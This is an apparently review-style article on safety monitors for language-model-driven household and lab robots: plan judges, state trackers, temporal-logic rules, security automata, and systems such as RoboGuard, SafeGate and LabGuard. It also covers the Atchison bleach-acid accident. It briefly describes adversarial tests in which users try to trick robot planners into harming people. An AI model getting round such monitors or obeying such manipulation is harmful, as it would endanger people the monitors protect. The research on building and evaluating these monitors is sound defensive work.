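To train and test it, Chen and colleagues created a dataset called MSP-Safe. They combined 28 kinds of scene with 12 types of hazard to generate pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, which makes one of the two riskier. The difference is in the instruction in some pairs and in the room in others. The pairs with different rooms matter because many risks depend on where objects and people are and do not appear in the text of a plan, as the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out. Six planners then wrote plans for the tasks.

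Three AI models judged each plan separately, and the majority decided its label. The judges had to consider how the steps affect each other, how the plan interacts with the room, and whether a danger appears at once or later. They also received a safety hint written when the task was created. The training set contains 13,692 plans, 8,060 of them unsafe. On a random 1% of these plans, the majority agreed with human experts 96% of the time. For the test set of 1,992 plans, half of them unsafe, experts reviewed every label and removed plans that were labeled wrongly or that they could not resolve. This makes the test labels more trustworthy, but it may also make the test easier than real life, where borderline plans occur.

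Chen and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, in three stages. First, each model learned to reproduce the labels and reasons in the training set. Next, it wrote its own answers and, at each word, adjusted its probabilities towards those of a teacher, a much larger model trained on the same data. Finally, it trained on complete answers, using one of its own if it already favoured the correct verdict on a plan and one from the teacher otherwise. Most of the improvement came from the first stage. For the smaller model, the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe plans caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 64.4 to 79.0 after the first stage and to 82.3 after all three.

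The table compares PlanGuard with other monitors on the test set. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that Chen and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Type | Accuracy | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard-2B | trained whole-plan judge | 87.2% | 87% | 13% |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | trained whole-plan judge | 82.2% | 82% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | general model, whole plan | 81.4% | 82% | 19% |
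| GPT-5.5 | general model, whole plan | 79.8% | 68% | 9% |
| EMBGuard-2B | step filter | 60.9% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | content filter | 57.0% | 19% | 5% |

Llama Guard missed four out of five unsafe plans, which is unsurprising. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) explains that the family of models it belongs to classifies a chatbot's prompts and responses. These filters look for harmful content, and a plan to put napkins beside a stove contains nothing offensive or malicious. GuardTrace-VL, the best of the three content filters tested, was 64.0% accurate. A company that already uses a content filter for its robot's conversations should not rely on it to catch dangerous plans.

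EMBGuard caught just as many of the unsafe plans as PlanGuard-2B did, but scored lower because it flagged five times as many safe ones. Chen and colleagues take PlanGuard's higher score as a sign that evaluating complete plans is important, but this test does not show that a step filter misses dangers that a whole-plan judge finds. Many of the unsafe plans may contain a step that is dangerous by itself, and a filter that flags so much will catch many of the others by accident.

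PlanGuard's lead over the general models also calls for some caution. It was trained on thousands of plans labelled by the same procedure as the test plans, while the general models received only a prompt. Part of its advantage may therefore come from learning the judges' threshold for calling a plan unsafe. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms than PlanGuard-2B but missed more unsafe plans, which might mean only that its threshold was higher. But PlanGuard-2B still reached 84.8% on types of hazard absent from its training data, so it had not simply memorised a list of dangers. More capable general models, such as the GPT-6 Astra used in *LEASH*, have also come out since GPT-5.5.

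An accuracy of 87% would still mean many false alarms in a home, because most plans there are safe. Suppose again that one plan in a hundred is dangerous. For every hundred plans, PlanGuard-2B would raise about 13 false alarms and have an 87% chance of catching the dangerous one, which works out to roughly 15 false alarms for each dangerous plan caught. A robot that does ten chores a day would stop needlessly about nine times a week.

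### Fifty tasks in which every step looks safe

Chen and colleagues made a separate diagnostic test to find out whether reading the whole plan helps detect dangers that arise between steps. It has 50 tasks with ordinary instructions, each with one safe and one unsafe plan for the same starting picture. Every step of the unsafe plan appears safe when judged alone, but carrying out the steps in order creates a danger. AI models generated the tasks, plans and pictures, and experts kept those that were valid and difficult.

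Chen and colleagues tested three models on the 100 plans in two ways. In the stepwise version, the model judged each step against the starting picture, and the plan counted as unsafe if the model flagged any step. In the other version, the model read the whole plan and gave one verdict. The counts in the last two columns are again calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Unsafe plans caught (of 50) | Safe plans flagged (of 50) |
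|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard-2B | stepwise | 49% | 32 | 33 |
| EMBGuard-2B | whole plan | 55% | 27 | 22 |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | stepwise | 58% | 31 | 23 |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | whole plan | 60% | 39 | 29 |
| PlanGuard-2B | stepwise | 56% | 30 | 24 |
| PlanGuard-2B | whole plan | 67% | 44 | 27 |

The stepwise results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, as the argument about order implies. If each pair had contained the same steps in two different orders, a filter that always gave the same answer to the same question would have scored exactly 50%. The small departures from 50% mean that at least some pairs also differ in the steps themselves. When a stepwise model caught an unsafe plan, it did so by flagging a step that the experts considered harmless, and it flagged the safe plans almost as often.

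With only 100 plans, the figures are imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For PlanGuard-2B judging whole plans, this is √(0.67 × 0.33/100) ≈ 0.047, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 76%, so the model was very probably doing better than guessing. For the same model judging step by step, the interval is about 46% to 66%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

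It is less certain that the 11-point gain from reading the whole plan is real. Both methods judged the same plans, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often their verdicts differed. If they differed on 25 plans, a gain of 11 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but if they differed on 50, it easily could. If the two results had come from separate sets of plans, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 24 points. For the smaller PlanGuard, the gain was only two points, which is no evidence of an improvement.

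When PlanGuard-2B was given whole plans, it caught 44 of the 50 unsafe ones, about the same share as in the main test. But it also flagged 27 of the 50 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 54%, compared with 13% in the main test. This may be because it detects the ingredients of an accident, such as bleach and an acid in the same plan, but often fails to work out whether the order of the steps or a rinse in between makes the plan safe.

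Training may have contributed to this. The paired tasks in MSP-Safe differ in the instruction or the room, so they teach a model which requests and objects signal danger, but not specifically how to compare two orders of the same steps. PlanGuard also gives its verdict before its reason, so it cannot write out what is in the bucket after each step before deciding. A model that reasoned first might do better, though it would take longer.

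The diagnostic test leaves out the comparisons that would be most useful for choosing a monitor. Chen and colleagues ran only the three small models on it, so it doesn't show how well a large general model would judge such plans. They also gave the stepwise models the starting picture at every step, so nobody has tested these plans with a step filter that receives the updated state of the room. Such a filter might do much better because its input could include, for example, the fact that the bucket already holds bleach.

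## How does a monitor that tracks the state of the room work?

A state tracker keeps a record of the room, updates it after each step and checks the new record against a list of rules. When the robot reaches the descaler in the kitchen plan, the record already lists bleach in the bucket. The monitor doesn't have to recognise a clear liquid in a picture, as a step filter would, or work out the bucket's contents while reading the plan, as a whole-plan judge would. But someone has to write down what each step does to the room and which states are dangerous.

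### The algorithm

The tracker starts with a description of the room, s₀. It also needs the preconditions and effects of every type of step, and a list of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every world state during the plan. It then works through the plan:

1. Set the current state s to s₀.
2. Take the next step, a. If s does not meet the preconditions of a, report that the robot cannot carry out the plan.
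3. Apply the effects of a to obtain the new state, s′ = M(s, a).
4. Check every invariant in s′. If one fails, report the step and the invariant.
5. Replace s with s′ and go back to 2. After the last step, check any conditions on the final state, for example that all burners are off.

The monitor can run this loop on the whole plan before the robot moves. It can also run it during the task, computing s′ just before each step and using the robot's sensors to correct the record afterwards. The validator in DESPITE works in much the same way, but adds to a danger counter instead of raising an alarm.

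For the kitchen plan, the record needs the robot's location and three other entries.

The monitor keeps a list of what is in the bucket. Pouring a substance in adds it to the list, and rinsing the bucket clears the list. The invariant is that no container holds two substances that react dangerously, and the monitor checks this by looking up each pair in a table. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for laboratory robots that also uses such a table instead of simulating the reaction.

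The monitor tracks whether the burner is on. The invariant is that whenever the burner is on under a pan of oil, the robot or an awake adult must be in the kitchen, so the sleeping resident doesn't count.

The exits form a graph whose points are places and whose lines are the passages between them. The kitchen's back door leads to the yard, its front door leads to the hall, and stairs join the hall to the cellar. Suppose the hall also has a door to the street. The yard and the street count as outside. A heavy box in front of a door removes that door's line from the graph. The invariant is that every occupied place keeps a path to the outside.

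To check this, the monitor starts at an occupied place and marks every place it can reach through one free passage. It repeats this from each newly marked place until it marks the yard or the street, or there are no new places to mark. In a house with a dozen rooms, this takes almost no time. The search also detects blocked routes beyond the kitchen, which a count of the kitchen's free doors would miss. For example, if the robot put the second box at the street door, the resident could still leave the kitchen but could reach only the hall and the cellar.

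The monitor needs a separate set of passages in its graph for each occupant, because the frail resident can't get past a box that the robot could push aside.

This is what the tracker records for the kitchen plan:

| Step | Bucket | Burner | Robot | Free kitchen doors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | off | kitchen | both | all rules hold |
| 1. Pour bleach cleaner | bleach | off | kitchen | both | all rules hold |
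| 2. Heat the oil | bleach | on | kitchen | both | all rules hold |
| 3. Box at back door | bleach | on | kitchen | front | all rules hold |
| 4. Cellar trip | bleach | on | cellar | front | oil unattended |
| 5. Pour descaler | bleach, acid | on | kitchen | front | incompatible contents |
| 6. Box at front door | bleach, acid | on | kitchen | none | incompatible contents; resident has no path out |
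| End of plan | bleach, acid | on | kitchen | none | burner still on |

The table continues past the first alarm because a planner can repair a plan more easily if it receives all the problems at once. The tracker also distinguishes the two plans that a step filter could not tell apart. The list never holds both substances if the robot rinses the bucket between pouring the bleach and pouring the descaler, but it does if the robot rinses the bucket before pouring either one.

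The row for step 4 shows the room while the robot is in the cellar. If the planner wrote the whole trip as one step that ends with the robot back at the stove, the invariant would hold before and after the step, and the tracker would not detect the danger. Someone therefore has to divide long steps finely enough that the record includes every state that matters.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary statements about a state. G p means that p is always true, from now on, and F p means that p is eventually true, now or at some later moment. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test household plans against formulas of this kind. Some of their rules are invariants, and others concern the order of events. Two rules for the kitchen would be:

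G ¬(bleach in bucket ∧ acid in bucket)

G (burner on → F burner off)

The bucket rule forbids bleach and acid from ever being in the bucket together. The burner rule requires that whenever the burner is on, it is off at some later time.

A monitor that has only a record of the past can detect a violation of the bucket rule but not of the burner rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that explain why. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program ends, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a *safety property* if every execution σ outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point i, after which no continuation β can repair it:

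σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σ₁…σᵢβ ∉ P.

P is a *liveness property* if every finite history α still has some continuation β that satisfies it:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

In the technical sense used here, a safety property is a rule that stays broken once it is broken, whether or not anyone could be hurt. The bucket rule is a safety property because nothing that happens later can change the fact that the bucket has held both substances. "The burner is eventually switched off" is a liveness property, which no finite history can violate. Even if the burner has been on for three hours, the robot could still switch it off in the next minute. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a burner that has been on for more than ten minutes has permanently broken the rule "off within ten minutes".

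Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot stays at the stove until the burner is off" requires that the robot never leave before the burner is off, which is a safety property, and that the burner eventually be off, which is a liveness property. A monitor that uses only past events could detect only a violation of the safety property, which occurs when the robot leaves too early.

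A monitor that reads a complete plan in advance can do better. If the plan ends with the burner on, and that last state repeats forever, the burner is never switched off and the rule fails. The algorithm's check of the final state relies on this reasoning. However, the check covers only the plan, and the robot may still fail to turn the knob as planned.

### What stopping the robot can achieve

Detecting a violation is useful only if the monitor can also prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program just before a violation. Such a monitor can run a *security automaton*, which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and transitions that take it from one state to another when a certain input arrives. The monitor allows the program's next step if the current state has a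 transition for it, and otherwise stops the program. One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file.

An automaton for the bucket could have three states: "no bleach or acid", "bleach" and "acid". Pouring bleach into the clean bucket moves the automaton to "bleach", and rinsing moves it back. The "bleach" state has no transition for pouring acid, and the "acid" state has none for pouring bleach, so the monitor blocks those steps. A state tracker is a much larger automaton of the same kind. With four possible contents of the bucket, two settings of the burner, four combinations of free doors and two places for the robot, the kitchen record can take 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 64 values. To avoid drawing every state, Schneider recommends storing an automaton's state in variables, as the contents list and the graph do.

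Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce all of them, because time keeps passing after a monitor halts a program. For example, "off within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the robot. Stopping the robot in the cellar would guarantee that the burner stays on.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce the rule "do not light a burner for ten minutes after a smell of gas" because it can block the lighting. It cannot enforce a ten-minute limit on how long a burner stays lit by blocking an action, because the event that breaks that rule is a clock tick.

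A monitor that can act for itself has more options. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors that can insert and suppress actions can enforce all reasonable safety properties and some liveness properties. A monitor with its own control over the burner could switch it off after nine minutes. Their model assumes that an inserted action happens immediately, but a robot in the cellar needs three minutes to reach the stove.

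Even stopping a robot takes some care, because its actions last longer than a program's instructions. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents a monitor for ROS 2, a common software platform for robots. In a simulation, the monitor lets a mobile robot drive only when the arm is in a safe pose, and rejects new arm movements while the robot is driving. It can refuse a movement that the robot's software has not yet accepted, but once the movement is accepted, it has to send a cancellation. It must therefore track which movements are under way as well as the state of the room.

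### From general rules to rules about one room

The kitchen's rules refer to one particular bucket and two doors. A robot that works in many homes needs new rules in each, and no engineer will be there to write them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which derives rules for a specific home from general ones.

The designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not to harm anyone or block exits, and a list of the commands the robot can execute. As the robot moves about, it builds a map of places and objects. For each rule, a language model that never receives the user's instructions reasons about how the rule applies to the map and writes a temporal-logic formula. If the map contains a person, it may write G ¬goto(person), which means the robot must never go to the person. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and", turns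 the result into an automaton, and checks the plan against it. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

The model writes new rules as the map grows. In one experiment, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so no rule applied and the robot could explore. Once the robot detected someone, the model wrote a rule about that person, and RoboGuard blocked the plan to drive to them.

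One of the published examples shows how a rule can lose its meaning in translation. For a doorway, the model reasoned that the robot must not block it and so must leave immediately. The formula it wrote was

G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)),

which requires only that the robot leave eventually. A robot that stood in the doorway for an hour and then moved on would comply. The formula also refers to the robot's own movements and not to objects it leaves behind, so it wouldn't cover the boxes in the kitchen plan.

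The tests concentrated on malicious users who tried to trick the planner into causing harm. RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot still completed all the safe test tasks. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the step-by-step reasoning, the share of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In an example without reasoning, the model left out the rule about the person and banned the robot from the doorway altogether. These results are good evidence that the rules resist manipulation, but weaker evidence about honest plans whose dangers build up over several steps, which the tests did not examine separately.

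### SafeGate's contracts

Obi and colleagues' system, SafeGate, also uses a language model to look for hazards, but takes its formal rules from a library that people wrote. The model analyses the command alone, then with the room, and then with what is known about the user. Each time, it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for actions that succeed but leave the room dangerous. It also lists missing information, such as what is in an unlabelled bottle.

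SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in the library, which draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. It uses fixed rules to decide what to do with the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, defers to a person if critical information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorises it.

For an authorised command, the matching templates supply a contract with three parts:

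- *Invariants* must hold in every state.
- *Guards* must hold before a particular type of action. A guard on pouring might require that the container hold nothing incompatible with the new liquid.
- *Abort conditions* describe dangers that must never become true, such as smoke above the stove.

The planner receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan. A verifier then computes the states s₀ to s_L that the plan would produce and checks the contract in each one. It uses Z3, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once. If a check fails, the verifier reports the step and the condition that failed, and the planner tries to repair the plan. SafeGate rejects the command if the planner can't do so within a set number of attempts. During the task, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after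 it.

If the contract had only an invariant about the bucket's contents, the runtime monitor would detect the violation only after the robot had poured the descaler. Preventing the violation would require a guard on pouring or the earlier check of the plan. Another weakness is that the monitor halts the robot and refuses all further actions after any violation, so with oil on the stove, the robot couldn't switch off the burner.

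On a set of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. With only 100 unsafe commands tested, the true error rate on such commands could still be as high as about 3%. GPT-4o, the language model inside SafeGate, also authorised no unsafe commands when it judged them directly, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. RoboGuard authorised 39% of the unsafe commands, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because it was designed to check plans against a map rather than to judge commands.

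Obi and colleagues also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. In ten, the danger came from a combination of things that were harmless by themselves. In another ten, important information was missing, and in the last ten, the action was safe but left the room dangerous for someone later. SafeGate blocked all 30, and RoboGuard authorised 28. SafeGate's results on the safe commands suggest that it was not simply blocking everything, which would also have scored 30 here.

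Neither experiment tested the state tracker. SafeGate only analysed the 230 commands and decided whether to authorise, reject or defer them, and in the simulator it blocked every task before execution. Obi and colleagues report only that the contracts, the plan check and the runtime monitor worked usefully on a real robot, and they give no figures. SafeGate's scores are therefore evidence that a language model combined with fixed rules can screen commands well, but it is still unknown how many dangerous plans its tracker would catch.

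### Looking back and looking ahead

*RoboSafe* (2025) provides better evidence about monitoring during a task. Before each action, its monitor checks the robot's recent actions and the current camera view, but it does not keep a full record of the room.

The backward-looking check covers rules about the order of actions. At the start of the task, a vision-language model reads the instruction and writes three kinds of rules. A *prerequisite* requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before turning it on. An *obligation* requires a follow-up within a certain number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. An *adjacency* rule requires the follow-up immediately. When the robot breaks a rule, the monitor inserts the missing action into the plan and lets the robot continue. Ligatti and colleagues studied this kind of monitor,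 which can add actions as well as stop them.

An obligation is easier to enforce when its deadline is counted in steps instead of minutes, because a monitor can block the next step but can't stop time from passing. However, a limit counted in steps doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Two steps might take twenty seconds at the worktop, or thirteen minutes if one is the trip to the cellar. Timed rules are also hard to test. Zhan and colleagues left them out of *SENTINEL* because the household simulators they could use don't keep accurate time.

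The forward-looking check covers actions that are dangerous in the current scene. The model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar cases from a memory of past decisions, and writes a short program to test the proposed action. For example, before the robot turns on a microwave, the program might check whether there is metal inside. If the test finds a danger, the monitor blocks the action.

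The researchers tested the monitor with three kinds of planner, all using GPT-4o, on tasks from SafeAgentBench. These are the averages over the three planners:

| Measure | No monitor | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions carried out | 84.1% | 4.8% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Safe tasks completed | 96.2% | 89.0% |

The monitor prevented most immediate dangers and only modestly reduced the number of safe tasks the robot completed. By contrast, a model that judged each action directly allowed 7.6% of the hazardous instructions but let the robot complete only 24.1% of the safe tasks.

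The monitor helped much less on the long tasks, which are closest to the kitchen plan because the danger depends on the order of the steps. Nearly two-thirds of these tasks still had no safe plan, and some of the safe plans failed in execution, so the robots carried out a safe plan on only 32% of the tasks. The researchers describe such tasks as inherently difficult for all three planners. Another likely cause is that the model writes the ordering rules at the start, from the instruction alone, and the backward-looking check can't enforce a rule that the model left out.

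### Dangers that no rule names

The main objection to state tracking is that a tracker catches only the dangers its rules and variables describe. Obi and colleagues write that checking against constraints is "structurally blind to everything else". *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* likewise lists an incomplete specification and an outdated record of the room among the reasons such protection fails.

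The omission can be in the rules, in the variables or in the effects of the steps. If the table of incompatible substances has no entry for bleach and descaler, the tracker will record both in the bucket and raise no alarm. A missing effect is harder to notice. Suppose the robot mops the floor with bleach from the bucket, but the description of mopping leaves out that bleach ends up on the floor. If the robot later spills descaler there, the tracker will have no record of the bleach and won't raise an alarm.

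Even perfect rules can't reliably separate hazardous states from safe ones if the tracker omits a variable that distinguishes them. Let r(s) be the tracker's record of the state s. If r(s) = r(s′), where s is hazardous and s′ is not, the monitor must classify both the same way, so it either misses the danger in s or raises a false alarm in s′. For example, a tracker that records only how full a bucket is has the same record for equally full buckets of bleach and water. Zhan and colleagues give household examples of such hazards, including a lit candle close to paper and a phone where it may get wet. A check of the written plan can't detect these because the plan doesn't contain exact positions.

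The comparison in *RoboSafe* suggests that the objection is serious in practice. One of the alternatives, AgentSpec, used hand-written rules. It hardly interfered with safe tasks, and the robots completed 91.2% of them, but they still carried out about 66% of the hazardous instructions. A longer list of rules would presumably have done better, so the 66% figure applies only to those particular rules, not to hand-written rules in general.

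More rules can be added to the monitor, because a program can check a long list as reliably as a short one, unlike a planner that has to track the rules itself. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on Safety Chip, a rule checker for the four-legged robot Spot. With formulas that experts had checked, Safety Chip kept the robot safe as the number of constraints grew, while the same planner with the constraints in its prompt did not stay safe. The rules are difficult to write, though, and experts can't write them for every home.

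Language models could write the rules instead, as they do in RoboGuard and RoboSafe. Zhan and colleagues measured how well models translate a safety rule from English into temporal logic, using a program to test whether the result was logically equivalent to the correct formula. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 84.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.4%, GPT-5.5 71.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 1.2%. The three stronger models made no grammatical errors, so a program that checks only grammar would accept their wrong formulas. If a task needed five rules and the best model's errors were independent, it would translate all five correctly about 43% of the time (0.845⁵). Some of the wrong formulas may be stricter than necessary and cause only false alarms. But the test was easier than the real job, because the models were given the rule and didn't have to think of it.

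Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, tested whether a model can also generate the rules. Their system, CORE, receives only general guidelines and the robot's camera images. If its vision-language model detects a wet-floor sign, for example, it writes a rule that the area around the sign is unsafe, and a controller keeps the robot away. CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason about the scene. This is direct evidence that a model can supply rules nobody wrote in advance. However, these rules concern where a robot may drive, and the sign of danger is visible. If a bucket of bleach looked like a bucket of water, a picture of the kitchen would not prompt a rule about bleach.

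A designer can also have people check the model's rules before the robot uses them. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) did this for software agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings and shop returns. A model drafted the rules from the company's policy document, and the researchers checked the draft against the document clause by clause, correcting errors and adding missing rules. Their system verifies each plan before it starts and also blocks any action that would break a rule. It broke no rules in 207 tasks, while the best alternative complied in at most 93%. Perfect compliance is expected from a monitor that blocks every violation, so the more informative result is that the agents also completed more tasks than with any alternative. They did so because the verified plan gave them another way forward when the monitor blocked an action. Designers of a household robot could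 not check that their rules are complete in the same way, because nobody has written a policy document for a kitchen.

The remaining reply is to ask a person when no rule applies, as SafeGate does when the language model identifies a hazard for which the library has no template. This weakens the objection, because the model can probably identify far more hazards than the library contains. But a hazard still goes undetected if the model doesn't identify it and the library doesn't cover it.

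The evidence on deferral is mixed. Some of the 230 commands were too ambiguous to judge without more information, and SafeGate deferred on only 28.3% of them. GPT-4o by itself deferred on 91.3%, but it also deferred on 48.2% of the safe commands, so the robot's owner would have to answer questions about half of its ordinary chores. Even a well-chosen question may not get a good answer. When a template is missing, SafeGate asks the user to create one, and a homeowner who didn't know that descaler reacts with bleach could hardly write a rule against mixing them.

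## How do laboratories and chemical plants guard against dangerous combinations?

Chemical plants guard against dangerous combinations by working out in advance what could go wrong at each stage and installing equipment that blocks the worst mistakes. Researchers are now building similar safeguards for laboratory robots, using software that tracks what each container holds. In a test, one such system caught 41 of 70 unsafe situations. It had no check for more than half of those it missed.

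### Studying a process before it runs

The usual way to look for dangers in a chemical process is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, and it has since become standard practice worldwide, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guidance *Effective revalidation of risk assessments delta HAZOP*. The international standard for the method is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

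In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, as the consultancy Primatech describes it, a team divides the process into parts, such as pipes and vessels, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to what each part is meant to do. Applying "more" to temperature, for example, gives the deviation "too hot". The team then identifies the deviation's possible causes and consequences, and the safeguards against it. One guide word can produce several deviations. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* gives the example of "more reaction", which can mean a faster reaction or a larger amount of product. Other guide words, such as "before" and "after", cover steps done in the wrong order.

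Some processes, like a robot's plan, run as a series of separate steps. For these, the UK Ministry of Defence advises the team to obtain a list of every step and the state of the process during each one, such as whether a fill line is open.

Writing down those states would expose the danger in the kitchen plan, because the team would see "bucket contains bleach" beside "pour the descaler." A team using only the guide words might miss it, because they direct attention to departures from the intended process, and the kitchen plan is dangerous even when the robot carries it out as intended.

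A company can afford to have engineers study a process that will run for years. A household robot might write ten new plans a day, so people couldn't study each one, but they could study the types of steps the robot uses and the rules for those steps.

### Interlocks

When a study finds a serious danger, engineers can install an interlock, which stops or prevents an action while the equipment is in the wrong state. For example, a switch keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open.

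An interlock resembles the automaton that blocks the descaler when the bucket holds bleach, but an interlock usually gets the state from a switch or sensor, whereas the automaton works it out from the steps so far. An interlock therefore still works if somebody has changed the equipment without recording it. An alarm offers less protection because it only alerts people, who then have to act in time.

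### The acid delivery in Atchison

On the morning of 21 October 2016, a truck made a routine delivery of sulfuric acid to an MGPI Processing starch plant in Atchison, Kansas. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the resulting accident in *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017).

The plant kept sulfuric acid and concentrated bleach in separate outdoor tanks. Drivers filled them through pipes about 18 inches apart with identical fittings. Staff were meant to keep a padlocked cap on each pipe except during deliveries. An operator unlocked the acid pipe and went back inside. The bleach pipe was unlocked too, because its cap had lost a small metal ring that the padlock needed. The driver connected the hose to the first unlocked pipe he saw, which was the bleach pipe, then opened the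 valves and returned to the cab.

About 4,000 gallons of acid mixed with 5,850 gallons of bleach and released a cloud containing chlorine. County officials advised 11,000 people to shelter indoors. More than 140 people sought medical attention, and hospitals admitted six of them.

Both the operator and the driver assumed that only the correct pipe would be unlocked. If that had been true, connecting the hose to the unlocked pipe would have been safe. It was dangerous because another pipe was unlocked too. This differs slightly from the kitchen plan, in which the robot does what it intends at every step, because the driver meant to fill the acid tank but connected the hose to the wrong pipe.

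In March 2015, the company's own hazard analysis had identified the possibility of someone putting the wrong chemical into the bleach tank, but the safeguards it listed were mostly training and procedures. The written procedure required the operator to check the connection and to open the plant's valve personally. In practice, operators let drivers open the valve because the drivers were already wearing protective clothing, and some operators didn't know they had to check the connection.

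An alarm on the bleach tank went off at 7:59, about when the operators noticed the gas, but it didn't close any valve. The gas soon drove them out of the control room. The CSB concluded that an automatic shut-off would have stopped the acid long before emergency workers closed the truck's valve nearly 45 minutes later. The 6,500-gallon tank was already 90% full, so a valve that closed when the tank was full would have let in roughly 650 gallons of acid instead of 4,000.

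That would still have produced chlorine, because a level sensor can't distinguish acid from bleach. A fitting that accepted only the correct hose would have prevented the mixing without any sensor or record. After the accident, MGPI and the delivery company chose a uniquely shaped connection for the acid. In federal data from January 2014 to June 2017, the CSB found eight accidents similar to the Atchison one, with 44 people injured in total.

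### How LabGuard turns a sentence into a check

Laboratories have plenty of written safety rules, but a robot's controller can't apply an ordinary sentence. *LabGuard* describes a system that translates such rules into checks before the robot starts work. One of its examples is a rule for hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." A language model fine-tuned for the purpose turns the rule into a typed record, a form whose fields accept only certain kinds of entry:

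| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block the action |

A second program then turns the record into a monitor. It selects a ready-made check from a library based on the type of rule, and fills in the substances and any numerical limits. It rejects a record that names an unknown substance or needs a check the library doesn't contain.

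While the robot works, the system keeps a record of each container's contents, volume, temperature and capacity. Before the robot pours anything, the monitor looks up the liquid, the planned amount and what the destination already holds. It determines whether substances a and b are compatible by the rule

compatible(a, b) = 1 if b ∉ inc(a) and a ∉ inc(b), and 0 otherwise,

where inc(a) is the list of substances that are incompatible with a. The monitor will catch a dangerous pair as long as either substance appears in the other's list, so it tolerates an omission from one of the two lists.

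Checks on volume and temperature are simple arithmetic. If a 250 ml beaker holds 200 ml, for instance, pouring in another 80 ml would make it overflow. The monitor can let an action through, modify it or block it. If it finds no violation, it updates the record. The monitor does not use the language model at this stage.

### What LabGuard caught

The researchers tested the monitors on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. They compared LabGuard's translator with simple text matching and with rules that people had translated by hand:

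| Source of the monitor's rules | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 7 | 1 |
| Text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translator | 41 | 7 |
| Human translation | 54 | 4 |

Sixteen of the unsafe scenarios lay outside the implemented checks. Some required the monitor to track the heat from a chemical reaction. Every version missed all 16, but with human translations, the monitor caught the other 54. LabGuard's 29 misses therefore consist of these 16 and another 13 caused by translation errors, so a perfect translator would fix only the 13.

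This quantifies the objection that a tracker catches only the dangers its rules describe. The number depends on the choice of scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often a working laboratory would meet a danger that no check covers. The monitor's contribution is also smaller than 41, because seven unsafe scenarios counted as caught without it.

The translator didn't need to get every detail right. When the rules came from a type of source absent from its training data, the score for how closely its conditions matched the correct ones fell from 87.5 to 20.4, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. Once the translator has identified the type of rule, the substances and the actions covered, the ready-made check fills in most of the remaining details. A form with fixed fields may therefore tolerate more translation errors than the temporal-logic formulas that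 Zhan and colleagues tested, in which one misplaced operator can change the meaning of a rule.

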